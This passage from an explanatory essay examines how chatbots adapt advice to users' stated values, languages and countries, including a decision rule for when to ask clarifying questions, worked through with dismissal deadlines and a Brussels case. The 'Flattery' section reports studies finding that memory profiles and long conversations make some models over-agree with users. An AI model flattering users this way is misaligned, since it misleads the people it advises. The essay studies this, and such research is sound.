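A language model did the scoring, however, and human readers noticed a much smaller difference. On a six-point scale, they rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 in the adapted replies and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. Adaptation worked worst for users who care most about power, status or achievement, perhaps because developers train models to be cautious and considerate. The profiles all came from the United States, and the demographic prompt didn't include a country, so the experiment can't compare stated values with a stated nationality.

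Models can shift much further if the instruction is strong enough. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose entire worldview followed one supreme principle. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value, even when it was power or hedonism. Few users would write anything so extreme, and a person who values family usually values other things too.

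Evidence on whether a value carries over from one language to another is more indirect. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, changed models' internal activations, much as Veselovsky and colleagues did for countries. A change derived from Chinese dilemmas also shifted answers in five other languages, including Arabic and Spanish, so these models seem to represent some values in a way that is shared across languages. But the researchers chose the values, 12 "Chinese Social Values" such as patriotism and harmony, and most models already supported them strongly before the change.

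### What goes wrong with stated preferences

Many people don't state their preferences. Only 332 of the 1,500 paid participants in PRISM's survey used its optional box for other preferences. Oh and colleagues found that few users who mix languages say which one they want the reply in. People may be even less likely to volunteer how they weigh duty against freedom before asking about a care home.

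People's general statements about what they want can also differ from their choices. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what participants called important in the survey and what they later said decided their choice of reply. The conversations or the design of the task may partly explain this. Still, a preference the nurse saves in her settings may not fit a particular question about her mother.

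#### Preferences that have changed

Saved preferences also go out of date. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian. In the paper's example, a user establishes a preference by saying she likes savoury food. That preference becomes uncertain when she later mentions exploring bakeries, and it is revised when she says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

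They showed people dialogues like this and asked which reply was best. When the preference was established, 90.4% chose a reply that simply acted on it. When it was uncertain, only 8.5% did. Another 55.4% chose a reply that asked for information or checked the old preference, and 26.6% chose one that offered options without committing to any.

Eight models, by contrast, often acted on the old preference when they wrote their own replies. This was the main strategy in 83% of cases with an established preference, 59% with an uncertain one and 52% with a revised one. The models did worse in Hindi and Indonesian than in the other three languages. The percentages may not apply to values, because most of the dialogues came from simulated users and a taste for sweet food is easier to revise than a religious conviction. But people do change their minds about their parents, and a model that keeps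 applying what a user said last year can be as wrong as one that guesses the user's values from their language.

#### Flattery

A model that has learned a user's views may agree with them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students, an average of 90 queries each. They had models answer requests for personal advice with and without this background, and checked whether the replies pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

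Adding a memory profile increased over-agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so memory doesn't always make models more likely to over-agree.

A conversation can also make a model more agreeable without telling it anything about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation of this kind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tries to separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of the conversation itself by giving models profiles that match or don't match the person asking. This matters for design because deleting the nurse's profile won't help if any long, friendly conversation makes the model more agreeable.

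*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, distinguishes between agreeing with a user's false facts, confirming memories that the system never stored, and endorsing exaggerated claims about values. A model can respect the nurse's wish to put her mother first without doing any of these. It can plan around that wish and still tell her that she has underestimated the cost of home care.

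#### Requests that affect other people

Suppose a father saves the instruction "In our family, children obey their parents" and then asks how to read his adult daughter's messages. His preference is explicit, and the model can learn a lot about him from it, but the messages belong to his daughter. The model could refuse to help him spy on her and still help him raise his worries with her in terms that fit his values. Kirk and colleagues note more generally that preferences can conflict with other people's interests, and sometimes with the user's own.

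Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a company or political campaign could also use a profile of someone's stated preferences to manipulate them, because advice suited to a person's values is probably more persuasive to them. They want systems to tell users when content has been fitted to their values.

#### Preferences saved in another language

A bilingual user might save a preference in Spanish and ask for advice in English. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, shows that it stores some notes in the user's language, such as one in Italian saying that the user has rheumatoid arthritis. A model that reads the note can probably translate it. Finding the note may be harder, if the software searches a large store for notes relevant to the question.

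*One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026) tests a similar search in 12 Indian languages, matching descriptions of people to suitable instructions. The best system put the right match first 27.4% of the time when both texts were in the same language and 20.7% when they weren't. Commercial chatbots may work differently from the search tools tested, but their developers could easily check for the same drop in accuracy.

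The language of the reply can also affect its quality. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) found that every model it tested wrote better personalised text in English than in other languages, with the lowest quality in Estonian. The models wrote for particular groups and social-media platforms rather than for individuals with stated values.

### When a question is worth its cost

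If the user hasn't given relevant information, the model can ask for it. But each question takes time, and a chatbot that asked for country, religion and family history before every answer would be too tedious to use, so the model needs a rule for when to ask.

Let $c$ be a possible context of the user, such as a country, and $a$ an answer the model could give. $L(a,c)$ is the loss if a user in context $c$ gets answer $a$, $p(c \mid \text{signals})$ is the probability of that context given everything the model can observe, and $k$ is the cost of asking. The model should ask when

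$$\min_a \sum_c p(c \mid \text{signals})\,L(a,c) > k$$

The left side is the expected loss of the best available guess. A question is worth asking if that loss is larger than the nuisance of being asked.

The rule assumes that the user's reply removes all doubt and that the right answer then costs nothing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version, which compares the expected result after each possible reply with the result of acting now:

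$$\text{net value of } q = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - k$$

Here $V(b)$ is the value of the best action under the model's current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ denotes its beliefs after reply $y$ to question $q$. A vague reply changes the beliefs little, so the question is worth less. If no reply could change what the model believes or does, the question has no value as information, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out. For example, a model doesn't need to ask where someone lives before explaining how a drug acts in the body.

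Dong and colleagues tested their version with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These results show that a model can estimate the quantities well enough for the rule to be useful, though none of the tasks involved a user's culture.

#### A decimal comma and a dismissal

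Consider a user who asks two questions in Spanish without naming a country. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model assigns probability to only three countries: 40% to Mexico, 35% to Spain and 25% to Argentina. All losses are in units of one clarifying question, so $k = 1$.

The user first asks whether to write three and a half as 3,5 or 3.5. Mexicans usually use a point, while Spaniards and Argentines usually use a comma. A wrong answer is about as annoying as a question, so its loss is also 1. The expected loss is 0.4 for answering "comma" and 0.6 for answering "point". The model should therefore answer "comma" without asking, since 0.4 is the lower of the two and is less than the loss of 1 from asking. Mexico is the most likely country, but Spain and Argentina are together more likely, and both use a comma.

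The user then asks how long a dismissed worker has to challenge the dismissal. The basic limit is 20 working days in Spain, two months in Mexico and two years in Argentina. If the answer overstates the limit, the user can lose the whole claim, so we set that loss at 100. If it understates the limit, most people will just hurry, but some will wrongly conclude that they have missed the deadline and give up, so we set that loss at 5.

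| Answer | User in Spain (35%) | User in Mexico (40%) | User in Argentina (25%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 working days | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Two months | 100 | 0 | 5 | 36.25 |
| Two years | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

The most cautious answer is also the best guess, but its expected loss of 3.25 is above 1, so the model should ask. If the user mentions a Spanish employer and the probability of Spain rises to 90%, the expected loss of "20 working days" falls to $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the model can answer without asking.

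These losses are invented, and a developer would have to defend the real ones. Wrong probabilities are a bigger danger. If the model wrongly assigns a 99.9% probability that a user writing in Arabic lives in an Arab country, the remaining 0.1% adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, even with a loss of 100, so the model won't ask. The rule then fails the migrants who most need to be asked, because it protects only people whose situation is assigned a reasonably high probability.

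Questions also vary in how much they burden users. A second question is more tiresome than the first, and a question about religion is more intrusive than one about country. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tries to train assistants to require no more effort than users choose to give.

### Asking compared with listing the answers

The model could also give all three deadlines, each with its country, which counts as another answer $a$ in the rule. If the user's penalty is 0.8 for reading the longer reply and 1 for being asked, listing the deadlines is better than asking.

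People seem to make the same trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks, and the customer's taste was either fairly clear or unknown. With eight drinks, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they didn't know the customer's taste. With four, they listed all the drinks instead.

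A short calculation with their model shows why. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the likelier guess about the customer's taste is wrong, and $\delta$ the cost of listing everything. If a correct short answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing loses $\epsilon$ on average and listing always loses $\delta$. The loss from the better of the two is

$$\text{expected regret} = \min(\epsilon, \delta)$$

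so asking is attractive only if guessing is risky and listing is also costly.

In a second experiment, participants read requests, such as to fetch a pot from one of several cabinets. Their willingness to ask a clarifying question rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when there was more than one possibility, but only by about 4 points when a mistake would be serious. People may therefore be less sensitive to the stakes than the rule recommends. If so, a model that imitates them would ask too rarely about legal deadlines.

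For legal and practical facts, a labelled list also lets users find their own country without revealing it. But a complete list for Spanish would cover about twenty countries, and the model would have to get every entry right. A developer's instruction to be brief can also rule out a list, as when Wang and Suresh's demand for a single answer made models settle on American rules. When the list would be long, a reasonable compromise is to answer for the most likely country, name it clearly and ask the user to say if it's wrong.

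A model can also label moral advice, but by what users might care about rather than by nationality. For example, it could say, "If avoiding a break with your parents matters most, you could ask the employer for a later start." Users can then recognise their own priorities in the advice. "Moroccans would stay and Belgians would go" is a stereotype, even if the survey averages differ.

### Whether models ask

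Models can ask users for missing information, but often don't choose to when they should. In Dey and colleagues' test, only 18% of replies mainly asked for missing information when a preference had become uncertain. In these cases, models picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when shown four options, but wrote a suitable one 37% of the time. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns.

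*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a report from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes 1,200 conversations in which six models recommended recipes to a simulated user. The simulation was based on the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Another model judged how well the recipe suited the user and how hard the recommender had tried to understand them first. Some Llama models asked good questions and gave more fitting recipes. Aya-8B, a small multilingual model, improved only when the researchers explicitly prompted it to ask about the user's background.

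That seems to conflict with the results of Dey and colleagues, who tried five kinds of prompting, including explanations of each strategy, and found that none helped consistently. But their prompts left the model to judge when to use each strategy, whereas "ask about the user's background" is a direct instruction. A developer can easily get a model to ask questions by instructing it to, but some of the questions will be unnecessary. Teaching a model when to ask seems to take training, and Dey and colleagues' training method closed about a third of the gap in how acceptable the replies were to unfamiliar users.

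Asking doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the recipe conversations and roughly agreed with the judge about which models were better, but they found the recipes repetitive and clichéd. The conversations were all in English. The models were also fairly small, so the largest current ones may do better.

### A question from Brussels

A woman born in Morocco lives in Brussels. Her parents want her to stay near them, but an employer in a distant city has offered her a job. She asks a chatbot, in Arabic, whether to take it and how much notice she must give. No study has tested this exact question, but the evidence suggests how a model might respond to each signal alone, such as her language or where she lives.

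| Signal | Likely effect if the model relies on it alone | What it can reasonably govern |
|---|---|---|
| Query language: Arabic | A reply in Arabic, possibly with an Arab country's notice rules | The language and form of the reply |
| Stated country: "I was born in Morocco" | More family-centred advice, possibly with Moroccan rules | Background that she asks for or confirms is relevant |
| Jurisdiction: Belgium | The right notice rules, but nothing about her parents | Notice and other legal facts |
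| Explicit preference: "I want the job, but I don't want to lose my parents" | A plan for leaving and staying in touch | The weight given to career and family |

Her writing in Arabic is good evidence that she wants to read Arabic. Replying in Arabic may also improve the wording of the advice. Won and Hu found that, across languages including Arabic, advice written in the language was on average more concrete and more attentive to other people's feelings than English advice from a model playing a native speaker. That would help if she wants to rehearse the conversation with her parents. If she writes in Moroccan Arabic, the model can reply in it, but her dialect doesn't reveal whether she agrees with her parents.

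There is little support for inferring her values from her use of Arabic. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* measured how much closer each kind of prompt brought models to survey answers than plain English prompts did, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. Across the paper's languages, asking in the local language alone moved three of the four models slightly further from the survey answers (by 0.005 to 0.034) and the fourth 0.012 closer. Saying that the user was from the country did a little better, with changes ranging from 0.007 further to 0.038 closer.

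Even if the model matched Moroccan opinion perfectly, that wouldn't settle her question, because she has already said that she and her parents disagree, and they may hold the more typical view. Their objection could just as well be about her father's health as about custom, but if she says it has to do with custom, her birthplace could help the model explain why moving away might hurt them.

The answer to the legal question depends on jurisdiction. The rules that apply are normally those for her present job, not those of the city she may move to, and she might live in Brussels but work across a border. In Belgium, the notice an employee must give also depends on how long she has worked for the employer, so a model that knows the country still needs to know when she started. A wrong notice period could leave her owing her employer compensation, while the question takes her a few seconds to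 answer. By the rule above, the model should ask where she works and when she started, unless a short table of notice periods would be enough.

Her stated preference can't shorten the notice period, but it should matter most in the advice about her parents. If the model has a two-year-old note in its memory, written in French, that "family comes first", it should check whether she still feels that way. Putting family first might also mean earning enough to support them.

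If she has stated no preference, the model doesn't need to ask about her religion or how Moroccan she feels. It could reply in Arabic, ask where she has worked and for how long, and set out what she might gain and lose by going. It could then ask what worries her most about leaving. If she says she has already decided and only dreads telling her mother, the useful reply is a draft of what to say to her.
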